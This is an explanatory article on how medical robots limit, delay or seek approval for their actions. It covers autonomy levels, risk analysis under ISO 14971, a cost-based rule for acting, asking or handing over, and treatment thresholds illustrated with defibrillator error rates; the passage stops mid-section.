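# Programmed inhibitors in medical robots and how they weigh risk against outcome

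## Medical robots and how much they decide

Medical robots sense, compute and act physically on a patient or the patient's treatment. They include surgical arms, pumps that adjust a drug dose without a command for each change, and robots that help people walk or look after themselves. Some can do more than anyone yet lets them do, such as a knee-replacement robot from Monogram Technologies, an American company. The robot holds a saw on a mechanical arm and works from CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a semi-autonomous version for sale in March 2025. A fully autonomous version entered a clinical study in July 2025, according to Zimmer Biomet (2025), the implant maker that bought Monogram. The trade news site MedTech Dive reports that Zimmer Biomet plans to launch the semi-autonomous robot in 2027 and the fully autonomous one in late 2027 or early 2028.

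A programmed inhibitor is a mechanism that blocks, limits or delays an action a medical robot would otherwise take. Designers include inhibitors because a saw, needle or pump can finish its work before a person has time to intervene. But an inhibitor can also delay a cut or dose that the patient needs, so designers have to weigh the risk of an action (the probability of harm combined with its severity) against its potential benefit to the patient.

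An inhibitor can restrict a medical robot to giving advice, allow it to act only after a person authorises it, or allow it to act on its own within limits.

A medical device that gives advice can differ very little from one that acts. Heather Agler, an FDA official, described two examples in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026), her slides for an August talk. Both products use machine learning to recognise and follow surgical instruments in a camera picture. Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide marks on the screen where an instrument left the view, and the surgical team does the rest. Moon Surgical's Maestro robot moves the camera itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre. The recognition problem is nearly the same in both, but the Covidien product is advisory because it only displays its output on a screen.

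Authorisation is a qualified person's explicit permission, without which the robot cannot take a given action. It usually comes from the robot's supervisor, the clinician who watches the robot and can approve, reject or stop its actions. The HYDROS robot, which removes tissue from an enlarged prostate with a water jet, works this way. Its planning software finds the edge of the prostate on ultrasound and proposes landmarks for where treatment should start and end. The surgeon reviews and adjusts these landmarks on a touchscreen before the robot cuts, according to the device summary in Innolitics' *HYDROS Robotic System*.

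A machine that acts within limits needs no permission for each action. Insulin pumps that adjust delivery by themselves, for example, don't need anyone to approve each dose, but hard limits, which the planning software cannot override, cap what they can deliver. Limits can also restrain a person. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) mentions surgical robots with "virtual fixtures", software boundaries that guide or block an instrument as the surgeon moves it. Many machines combine limits with approval. A bone-milling robot waits for a surgeon to approve its plan, then mills inside the boundary that the plan sets.

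### Where an inhibitor can sit

Roboticists describe a robot's work as a sense-think-act cycle. The robot measures its surroundings, computes what to do, does it, and measures again. In Monogram's cleared knee robot an infrared tracker does the sensing, planning and control software does the thinking, and the arm and saw do the acting. (The hardware list that Innolitics gives for this robot also includes a foot pedal and "protective stops".)

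An inhibitor can act on sensing, by checking whether the measurements are good enough to continue. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots that work alongside clinicians, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend that a robot ask for confirmation, slow down, stop or hand back control when its confidence falls, when sensor data conflict or when the patient shows discomfort. An inhibitor can also act between planning and action. Authorisation fits naturally here because the supervisor has time to review the plan before anything touches the patient. An inhibitor can also act on the action itself, through hard limits or a monitor, which is software that runs separately from the planner, checks actions and can stop them. Wu and colleagues call this layer safe control and make it the final safeguard in the loop.

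A moving robot may go through its control cycle many times a second, far too fast for a person to approve each pass. A person can therefore approve only a plan or a task, and software or hardware has to check the individual movements. Agler's list of the risks of autonomy includes a machine error that takes effect before the user can interrupt it.

Each position also leaves a risk uncovered. A surgeon's approval of a good plan for a knee does not protect the patient if the leg shifts afterwards. If the software defines limits on where the saw may go relative to the bone, those limits are only as accurate as the tracker's estimate of where the bone is.

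### The levels from 0 to 5

A robot that does more by itself has more actions to inhibit. Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of robot autonomy in 2017, noting that one existed for road vehicles but not for medical robots. Lee, Baker and colleagues adapted it to surgery in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). The table uses their definitions and gives an example robot for each level at which they found one.

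| Level | Who does what | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon operates by hand, without a robot | None, by definition |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement continuously; the robot steadies, guides or restrains the motion | da Vinci, which repeats the surgeon's hand movements from a console |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon supplies the plan and selects a preprogrammed task; the robot carries it out | AquaBeam, a waterjet for the prostate |
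| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for this patient; the surgeon chooses or revises one; the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot picks the best plan itself; the surgeon approves it and supervises; the robot must be able to finish without help | None |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without approval; the surgeon may still step in | None |

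Researchers disagree about the bottom of the scale. Yang and colleagues put robots that simply follow the user's commands at level 0, which would include da Vinci. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot and put such robots at level 1. Yang and colleagues also meant their scale for medical robots in general, and their example for level 3 is a powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention.

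The step from level 3 to level 4 is the most interesting one for designers of inhibitors. At level 3, the surgeon chooses among the robot's proposals or changes them. At level 4, the robot proposes a single plan for the surgeon to approve or reject, and it may make minor changes to that plan during the operation. It may also prompt the surgeon to take over if its uncertainty grows too large, so the robot is partly responsible for determining when to stop. Under these definitions, only a level 5 robot operates without the surgeon's approval.

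### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

*Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1, 2017), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention, and treats it as a matter of degree. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, explain that the degree depends on four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The 0 to 5 scale simplifies this to a single number, which does not show which part of a decision the robot has taken over. A manufacturer can describe the four functions in words, give them binary scores or weight them. The technical report's examples include a bone-shaping robot, surgeon-driven surgical equipment and an automated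 defibrillator.

The prostate waterjet shows why the extra detail is useful. In Lee and colleagues' interpretation of AquaBeam, the surgeon supplies the treatment plan and the robot executes it. With its successor, HYDROS, software can propose the landmarks, but the surgeon still selects and the robot still executes. The device would probably move from level 2 to level 3 on the simpler scale, which makes the change sound larger than it is, since only the generating step has moved from person to machine.

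The four functions also make it easier to state what an inhibitor withholds:

- An advise-only machine generates options, and a person selects and executes.
- A machine that acts after authorisation generates and executes, but a person selects.
- A machine that acts within limits may do all four, and the inhibitor shrinks the set of options open to it.

IEC recommends that manufacturers avoid the word "automatic" when describing a degree of autonomy, and that they use "autonomous" with care, because it defines the word as having full autonomy. It is also reasonably undecided about whether autonomy is good for safety. It lists faster reactions and a lower overall level of risk among the reasons to add autonomy, but notes that in aviation, where designers often added autonomy to control risk, it has been a major contributor to fatal accidents. The document is guidance that manufacturers don't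 have to follow.

### What regulators have let through

Lee and colleagues used their version of the scale to classify the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots. Forty-two were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Besides TSolution One, the level 3 robots were ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants, and iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies.

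The dates only partly support the trend toward greater autonomy that Lee and colleagues see in their results. The FDA first cleared all three level 3 machines in 2015 or earlier, and no new ones in the following eight years. The growth was at level 2, with two new machines in 2017 and one in 2023. The review also found that the level 2 and level 3 robots all manage risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot will execute, so authorisation was the standard inhibitor for any surgical robot that did something by itself.

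Lee and colleagues' count leaves out robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound, because these need no incision, and their definition of a surgical robot excludes drug pumps and care robots. They also counted models rather than operations. Nagy and Haidegger reported that almost 7,000 da Vinci systems were in use by 2022 and had been used in more than 10 million procedures, so level 1 robots probably account for a larger share of robotic operations than their 86% share of models.

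HYDROS, cleared in August 2024 after the review, has planning software that draws on data from over 50,000 earlier procedures (Urology Times, 2024). Maestro's camera tracking and Monogram's semi-autonomous knee robot were also cleared after the review. In late 2025, the FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, both of which the surgeon controls from a console (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). None of these newer machines appears to reach level 4 under Lee and colleagues' definitions.

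### Why classifiers disagree

Other authors would say that level 4 arrived years ago. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) count robotic bone milling as level 4 because the robot removes the bone once the surgeon has approved the plan and matched it to the patient's anatomy. They also count laser eye surgery as level 4, because the laser runs its programmed sequence after the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye. They place pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at level 5 "in all but name", since these devices sense, decide and act on the heart for years without a clinician in the loop.

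*Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 article on dental robots, rates the same kind of work even lower. It assigns level 2 to machines that drill the jawbone by themselves according to a plan made before the operation. Different sources therefore place supervised robots that cut bone to a plan at level 2, 3 or 4.

The disagreement is mostly about criteria rather than facts. Gumbs and colleagues look at who or what changes the tissue, while Lee and colleagues look at who produces the plan and who picks it. By Lee and colleagues' test, laser eye surgery might only be level 2, because the surgeon supplies the parameters. The gap between the dental robots and TSolution One may be real if the dentist draws up the plan while TSolution One's software designs its own.

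Wu and colleagues propose that we stop giving a whole system one label. For each task, they would report separately what the robot can do, what its software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who approves it, overrides it and is responsible for it. That seems right for choosing inhibitors, because a robot's autonomy level is a poor guide to its danger. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure. Doctors accept pacemakers even though they act alone, while a level 1 robot can do great harm next to an artery.

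### What robots do by themselves in late 2026

Hospital robots now mill and drill bone to an approved plan, cut prostate tissue with water, harvest hair follicles, position biopsy guides and move cameras. Eye lasers, pacemakers and insulin pumps also act by themselves, if they count as robots. Surgeons still control most other medical robots. In September, Nordqvist (2026) noted in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons control the camera and all the instruments on da Vinci systems.

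Autonomous surgery on soft tissue remains in the laboratory. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) reports that the robot STAR has joined intestines in pigs. SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University, completed a 17-task gallbladder removal on all eight organs it was given, each outside a living body, according to Nordqvist. Regulators are preparing for more such systems. Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the FDA had scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on how to evaluate robots with autonomous or remote functions.

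## Working out which actions need permission

An autonomy level describes a whole robot, so it doesn't show which of the robot's actions need permission. A knee robot can stop its saw without permission, yet it should not start cutting until a surgeon approves the plan. Designers therefore have to label each action "act", "ask" or "hand over". "Act" means the robot goes ahead within its hard limits, "ask" means it waits for authorisation, and "hand over" means a person does the job instead.

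The procedure is to list the robot's actions and how each can go wrong, rate the probability and severity of each harm, and then assign the labels. Device manufacturers already have a standard method for rating harm.

### From a list of actions to a list of risks

The method is in ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a spinning cutter, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes somebody to the hazard. With a bone-milling robot, one such situation could be the patient's leg shifting so that the software boundary no longer matches the bone. Harm is the resulting injury.

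In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. As a hypothetical example, if the leg shifts unnoticed in 1 operation in 200, and 1 such shift in 10 damages a ligament, the probability of that harm is 1 in 2,000. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group for the standard, warns against recording only the worst case, since a milder harm that happens more often can carry more risk.

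Many manufacturers will not have numbers this exact. They can instead use a chart that rates severity from minor to fatal and probability from improbable to frequent. The ISO standard requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. It also excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure, some of which only a practitioner who knows the patient can make. So a manufacturer's labels are defaults that may not suit everyone.

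Published hazard analyses list what can go wrong with specific medical robots. For *Risk Assessment-Oriented Design of a Needle Insertion Robotic System*, eight engineers and two doctors scored the hazards of a robot that inserts needles into liver tumours. They rated needle deflection as the most probable hazard, and a collision with the CT scanner and a failure to follow the scanner's moving couch as the most severe. *Safety Issues in the Development of an Innovative Medical Parallel Robot* sorts the hazards of a robot for keyhole kidney surgery into mechanical, electrical, thermal and other types. The mechanical hazards include a collision between the robot's moving platform and the patient's body.

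Before using lists like these to decide which actions need permission, the designer has to link each hazard to the actions that could cause it, because a surgeon can authorise inserting a needle but not "needle deflection". The scoring can also mislead. The needle team added its probability and severity scores, so a hazard with 100 for severity and 15 for probability ranks level with one that has 15 for severity and 100 for probability. Calculating expected harm requires multiplying probability by severity, and adding the scores gives the same ranking only if they are logarithms.

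Manufacturers should also try other remedies before requiring permission. Van Vroonhoven lists the options for controlling a risk in order of preference: make the design inherently safe, add protective measures such as barriers and alarms, and give the user information such as warnings. An approval step relies on a person reading something and judging it correctly, so it probably belongs near the bottom of that list. If a hard limit can remove a hazard, the robot may not need to ask for permission. Manufacturers also have to check that a control adds no new risks, and an approval step adds at least the risk of delay.

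### Four questions that settle most cases

Whether a surgical robot should ask permission for an action depends on how much damage the action would do if it were wrong, and how much of that damage a surgeon could repair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with software agents, recommends asking a person whenever an action is irreversible, success is unlikely or the cost is over budget. That rule would be too strict for surgery. Removing bone is irreversible, so a milling robot would have to ask before every pass of the cutter.

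Whether an action needs permission depends partly on whether anyone would notice an error in time. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) compares ROBODOC, which mills bone, with STAR, which sews intestine. Bone is rigid, so the robot can measure it precisely and predict how it will behave. Soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so the supervisor has to check more often and think harder each time.

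Whether an action needs permission depends partly on how long the patient can wait. A patient having a planned knee replacement can usually wait a minute while the surgeon reads a screen. Implanted defibrillators act without permission because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping needs treatment immediately.

Designers shouldn't assume that a person would do better than the robot. Ficuciello and colleagues cite a comparison of 78 hip replacements in which surgeons prepared the thigh bone either by hand or with ROBODOC. The robot group had no thigh bone fractures during surgery and a better implant fit on X-ray. Some microsurgical tasks are at or beyond the limit of what human hands can do.

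For a hypothetical bone-milling robot, the answers might lead to these labels:

| Action | What could go wrong | Label and reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the cutter | The operation takes longer | Act: the robot can resume, and a short delay does little harm |
| Start milling to a new plan | The plan is wrong for this patient | Ask: nobody can undo the cut, and the patient can wait |
| Make the next pass within the approved boundary | The cutter strays slightly | Act: the surgeon has approved the plan, and the robot is steadier than a hand |
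| Resume after the leg has moved | The boundary no longer matches the bone | Ask: the surgeon can check the alignment first |
| Repair a damaged blood vessel | Almost anything, since the robot has no skill at this | Hand over: a surgeon would do better |

### A rule for act, ask or hand over

The questions can pull in different directions, for example when an action is both irreversible and urgent. A short calculation can then help. It needs five quantities:

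- *e* is the chance that the robot's intended action is an error.
- *L* is the loss from an error.
- *c* is the cost of asking, mainly delay and the supervisor's attention.
- *q* is the share of errors that the supervisor catches when asked.
- *H* is the cost of handing the task over, including the person's own mistakes.

The losses must all be in the same unit. If the robot's error is the hazardous situation, *e* is van Vroonhoven's P1. *L* is then the sum of the severities of the harms that could follow, each multiplied by its P2.

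A robot that acts has an expected loss of *eL*. A robot that asks incurs *c* every time, and the errors that the supervisor misses still reach the patient, so its expected loss is *c* + *e*(1 − *q*)*L*. Handing over costs *H*. Comparing these gives the rule:

- Asking beats acting when *eqL* > *c*, meaning that the loss the supervisor prevents is greater than the cost of asking.
- Handing over beats asking when *c* + *e*(1 − *q*)*L* > *H*.

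Suppose that *L* = 1000 and *c* = 1, so an error is as bad as a thousand interruptions, and that *q* = 0.4 and *H* = 20. Asking is better than acting when 400*e* > 1, so the robot should act only if the chance of error is below 0.25%. Handing over is better than asking when 1 + 600*e* > 20, so the robot should hand over if that chance is above about 3.2% and ask if it is between the two thresholds.

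If the supervisor catches 90% of errors, the robot should start asking for permission when its chance of error reaches about 0.11%, and hand over only when that chance exceeds 19%. The table gives the expected losses at four error chances.

| Error chance | Act | Ask, *q* = 0.4 | Ask, *q* = 0.9 | Hand over | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 20 | Act in both cases |
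| 1% | 10 | 7 | 2 | 20 | Ask in both cases |
| 5% | 50 | 31 | 6 | 20 | Hand over if *q* = 0.4, ask if *q* = 0.9 |
| 25% | 250 | 151 | 26 | 20 | Hand over in both cases |

A more careful supervisor widens the range in which asking is worthwhile, at both ends. A less careful one narrows it, and asking a supervisor who approves everything only adds delay. The range disappears when *q* falls to *c*/*H* (5% in this example). The robot should then act if its chance of error is below *H*/*L* (2% here) and otherwise hand over.

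If a person's error also costs 1000, an error rate above 2% on this action would push *H* above 20 through mistakes alone. So *H* = 20 is reasonable only where people are quite good at the task.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, traces rules of this kind to classical work on choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, and applies one to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The robot executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses it. Executing an unsafe instruction has a cost of 20, refusing a clear one has a cost of 4 and asking about a clear one has a cost of 1. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should therefore execute it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the doubt is whether the robot is able to carry it out, the threshold is two thirds. In text-based tests, the system executed none of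 142 unsafe instructions. The work was not medical, but it shows that a designer can derive thresholds from stated costs instead of tuning them by hand.

### Finding the numbers

The formula is simple, but its inputs are harder to estimate. Designers should estimate *e* by measuring how often the robot is wrong on cases held back for testing. The robot's own confidence can be a bad substitute. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated robot arm fail for known reasons and asked six small vision-language models to diagnose the cause. From camera images alone, the models did no better than always guessing the most common cause, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. They also did not ask less often when Pathak and Krishna raised the penalty for asking, although the best error threshold for asking depends heavily on that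 penalty.

Derner got more useful probabilities from language models by sampling each answer ten times, combining the votes with graded risk scores, and calibrating the result on known cases. So a robot's confidence may be usable after calibration.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a direct test for *q*. An institution can send reviewers some proposals it knows to be wrong, count how many they catch, and block those actions before they take effect. A hospital could do the same with surgical plans in a simulator. It would need to repeat the test, because the quality of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time.

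*L* is probably the hardest input to set, since it puts injuries and interruptions on one scale, and it can change what the robot should do. With an error chance of 1%, and *c*, *q* and *H* as in the first example, the robot should act if *L* is 100, ask if it is 1000 and hand over if it is 10,000. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, found a similar sensitivity in simulated diagnostic software. When they changed the weight of a missed disease relative to a false alarm by a factor of ten without readjusting the software, the expected risk was up to 196% higher than it needed to be. If a tenfold change in *L* would change an action's label, the label is a value judgement, and clinicians should make it openly.

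### What the rule leaves out

Supervisors sometimes reject correct actions, but the rule assumes they never do. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that wrongly dismissing a valid AI suggestion can harm patients, as can accepting a flawed one. A designer can account for this harm. Let *r* be the share of correct actions that the supervisor rejects and *G* the loss from each rejection. Asking then adds an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*rG*. In the first example, if *r* is 5% and *G* is 20, the robot should start asking at about 0.5% instead of 0.25%.

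The rule also treats *q* as fixed, but asking too often may reduce it. The best evidence for this comes from computer reminders and warnings rather than robots. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

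It is less clear how clinicians come to override alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that develops over time because of false alarms, and reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. But Ancker and colleagues looked for a gradual decline in clinicians' responses to new reminders and did not find one. Their results suggest that the number of alerts and how much they repeat matter more than how long a clinician has been seeing them.

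These findings don't transfer directly to robots, because a clinician tired of reminders ignores them, while a surgeon tired of approval requests may well press "approve" to get on with the operation. Still, if *q* fell by the same 30%, from 0.4 to 0.28, the range for asking in the first example would shrink to between about 0.36% and 2.6%. Because the loss of attention affects every request, including the important ones, an approval step that looks worthwhile by itself can make the whole set worse. This is a good reason to ask once for a whole plan and to repeat a question only if something has changed.

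Whether to ask permission also depends on timing and competing requests. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several software agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. They proved that no policy that treats each task separately can be optimal, because one agent's question delays the answers to the others. They also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. This may matter little for one robot and one surgeon, but it would matter more on a ward where several drug pumps and care robots depend on the same nurse.

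Finally, errors can spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple model of approval in which unreviewed mistakes cause further mistakes in later unreviewed actions. In this model, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed falls as errors spread faster. In bone surgery, for example, a mistake in matching the plan to the patient's anatomy shifts every cut that follows. The designer should count all of that damage in *L* for the matching step, so the step is a strong candidate for "ask" even if the robot rarely gets it wrong.

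### The argument for meaningful human control

Ficuciello and colleagues start from responsibility instead of the expected loss used in the rule above. Robots have no moral duties, and nobody can sensibly blame or punish them, so people have to answer for what a surgical robot does. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that this requires "meaningful human control" over the robot.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that having a person somewhere in the loop was not enough. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not meaningfully control the weapon. Ficuciello and colleagues apply the same test to surgery, where approval doesn't count if the surgeon lacks the time or information to make an informed judgement and act on it.

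What this demands depends on what the robot does:

- When the surgeon controls every movement, the design already provides meaningful control.
- When the robot restrains the surgeon's hand with a software boundary, the surgeon must be able to override it. If the robot drew the boundary itself using machine learning, the surgeon also has to check it more often.
- When the robot carries out a task, the surgeon must watch and be ready to interrupt, which is harder with soft tissue than with bone.
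- When the robot proposes plans, the surgeon must understand the reasons for them, compare them and decide in time. The robot may need to explain its proposals.

These demands can conflict with the reasons for building the robot. Ficuciello and colleagues give the example of sewing tiny blood vessels together. Automating this could let less experienced surgeons offer operations that few surgeons can do now. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, the less experienced ones may be unable to supervise it.

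The objection to token approval is convincing and fits the rule, under which asking is worthless when *q* is close to zero. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that designers of surgical AI assume the surgeon will check its output critically, but automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong) can defeat that check.

The argument from responsibility goes further than the rule, because it requires human control even where the robot makes fewer errors than a person would. But that control may not have to mean permission for each action. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (2024), a systematic review, also counts the decision to offer a robotic operation, and the readiness to take over if something fails, among a surgeon's responsibilities. A surgeon could plausibly be responsible for a robot's work on those grounds without approving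 every step, but the manufacturer and hospital would then bear more of the responsibility. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, argue that more autonomous robots already make it less clear how responsibility is divided between these parties, and that someone needs to settle the division in advance.

### The cost of requiring permission

The main objection to requiring permission is that waiting for it can harm the patient the robot is there to help. Ficuciello and colleagues raise this objection to their own position, and they accept that emergencies may justify giving up meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a similar tension in military robotics, between the benefits of autonomy and people's reluctance to give up control.

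Under this rule, urgency can change whether the robot needs permission. Suppose a patient starts to bleed, so every delay does ten times as much harm. If *c* rises to 10 and *H* to 200 while *L* and *q* stay the same, both thresholds rise tenfold. The robot should then act on its own up to an error chance of 2.5%, rather than 0.25%. A robot with an error chance of 1% would have had to ask before the bleeding started but should now act on its own.

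Ficuciello and colleagues discuss two ways to relax the requirement. In the first, the robot carries out its plan unless the surgeon vetoes it within a short time. This makes asking less disruptive but probably lowers *q*, because the surgeon has less time to find a mistake. In the second, the robot chooses and carries out a limited task with no human veto. They suggest this for severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, because a robot working inside the vessel might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could. They call this second approach "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels 3 and 4 on the scale of Yang and colleagues.

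No surgical robot worked this way when they wrote, so the benefit was hypothetical. Implanted defibrillators are the nearest working example, but they make a much narrower decision than a robot repairing an artery would. An emergency can also raise *e*, because blood may hide the anatomy, and the robot's measured error rate may come from routine cases. A designer who wants to remove the approval step for emergencies therefore needs error rates from emergencies, or at least from realistic simulations of them.

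## Putting the trade-off between risk and outcome into software

The rule for acting, asking or handing over compares expected losses. Software can also weigh risk against outcome by assigning a penalty to harm, capping its probability, or judging a plan by its worst cases. These methods can lead to different plans from the same facts, so the designer's choice of formula partly decides which plan the robot follows.

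### Treatment thresholds

The simplest method comes from medicine. In the 1970s the American physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further tests are available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. It gives each of four outcomes a utility, a number for how good the outcome is:

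- *U*1: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment.
- *U*2: the patient gets the treatment without having the disease.
- *U*3: the patient has the disease and goes untreated.
- *U*4: the patient has no disease and gets no treatment.

If *p* is the probability of disease, treating has an expected utility of *pU*1 + (1 − *p*)*U*2, and not treating has *pU*3 + (1 − *p*)*U*4. The benefit of treating a sick patient is *B* = *U*1 − *U*3, and the harm of treating a healthy one is *H* = *U*4 − *U*2. Treating is therefore better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

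*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit of treatment is four times the harm, the doctor should treat when the disease is more than 20% likely. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, this threshold falls to 1%. A machine that follows this rule needs an estimate of *p*, the probability of disease, and the ratio of harm to benefit.

Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing before deciding on treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. A doctor should treat above the upper one, withhold treatment below the lower one, and test in between. The middle range resembles the one in which a robot should ask a person.

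Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails when the disease is also the event that the treatment should prevent. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a drug to prevent another. If the next clot counts as both the disease and the bad outcome, the calculation counts it twice. They instead treat the patient's predisposition as certain. Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above a different threshold, the harm from treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and that harm is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 2.5%.

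### What a defibrillator's error rates imply

An automated external defibrillator (AED) makes this kind of treatment decision in seconds. It reads the heart's electrical signal through pads on the chest and determines whether the patient needs a shock. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers without pumping blood, and only a shock can stop it. A shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole), and it can disrupt a normal heartbeat.

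The Powerheart AED comes in semi-automatic versions, which advise the rescuer to press a button, and automatic ones, which give the shock themselves. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018), the models use the same technology to analyse the heart rhythm. The button is a weak form of authorisation, because most bystanders can't read a heart trace. It probably does more to protect anyone who is touching the patient.

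The American Heart Association set accuracy goals for AEDs in 1997, and national and international standards use them. The table compares these goals with results from 285 people in cardiac arrest whom the Paris Fire Brigade treated with AEDs. The results come from *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024). The first row gives sensitivity, the share of shockable rhythms for which the AED advises a shock. The other rows give specificity, the share of non-shockable rhythms for which it advises no shock.

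| Rhythm | Correct advice | Goal | Result in Paris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% (657 of 692) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (16 of 16) |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% (617 of 619) |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% (1,077 of 1,085) |

The goals seem to imply that a needless shock is worse than a missed one, since they tolerate an error rate of 10% for missed shocks but only 1% to 5% for needless ones. But the FDA's list of possible harms, which is in decreasing order of seriousness, puts failure to identify a shockable rhythm first and shocking a heart that is sustaining a pulse seventh out of twelve.

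The percentages are misleading because most patients don't need a shock. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010) cites a hospital study in which 23% of adults in apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm. Among 1,000 such patients, an AED with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss 23 of the 230 with a shockable rhythm and shock about 39 of the 770 without one. So the goals can allow more needless shocks than missed shocks.

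The threshold formula shows that these figures are compatible with a wide range of weights. The chance that the patient needs a shock is about 84% when this AED advises one and about 3% when it advises against one. Following its advice is therefore better than shocking everyone or no one if the treatment threshold is between 3% and 84%. In terms of *H* and *B*, a needless shock could be anywhere from 1/32 to 5.4 times as bad as a missed one. The range would be even wider for a more accurate AED.

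To narrow the range, we would need to know which trade-offs the manufacturer rejected. Krauthamer and colleagues explain that designers can trade sensitivity for specificity by moving a cut-off, and that most AEDs have one fixed setting. If a lower cut-off would catch one more case of fibrillation for every ten extra needless shocks, a manufacturer that rejects it is treating a needless shock as more than a tenth as bad as a missed case.

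Krauthamer and colleagues say the goals differ between rhythms because the risks and benefits of a shock differ, and a patient with a normal heartbeat has more to lose from a shock than one in asystole. A missed shock may only delay treatment, since a conventional AED checks the rhythm again every two minutes. The delay matters because the chance of restoring circulation is lower after longer fibrillation.

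The Paris AEDs could also test again. They looked for fibrillation during chest compressions, which distort the signal, and at that stage they were right about asystole only 86.5% of the time. A positive result therefore prompted the rescuer to pause compressions for a second analysis instead of triggering a shock. The second analysis rejected all 72 false alarms from asystole. However, 5.9% of the analyses during compressions led to a needless pause, typically of about 10 seconds.

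Choosing a cut-off is a judgement about errors, though it can look like a purely technical setting. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man who received a needless shock because the AED mistook small waves from the upper chambers of his heart for ventricular fibrillation. Its signal threshold was 0.08 millivolts, lower than in other AEDs. A low threshold presumably catches fainter ventricular fibrillation but makes this mistake more likely.

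### Prices, caps and worst cases

A threshold suits a yes-or-no decision, but a surgical robot planning a path has many options. Let *x* be a plan, *f*(*x*) its cost in time or accuracy, and *L* the uncertain loss to the patient. A designer can then add risk to the robot's objective in three ways:

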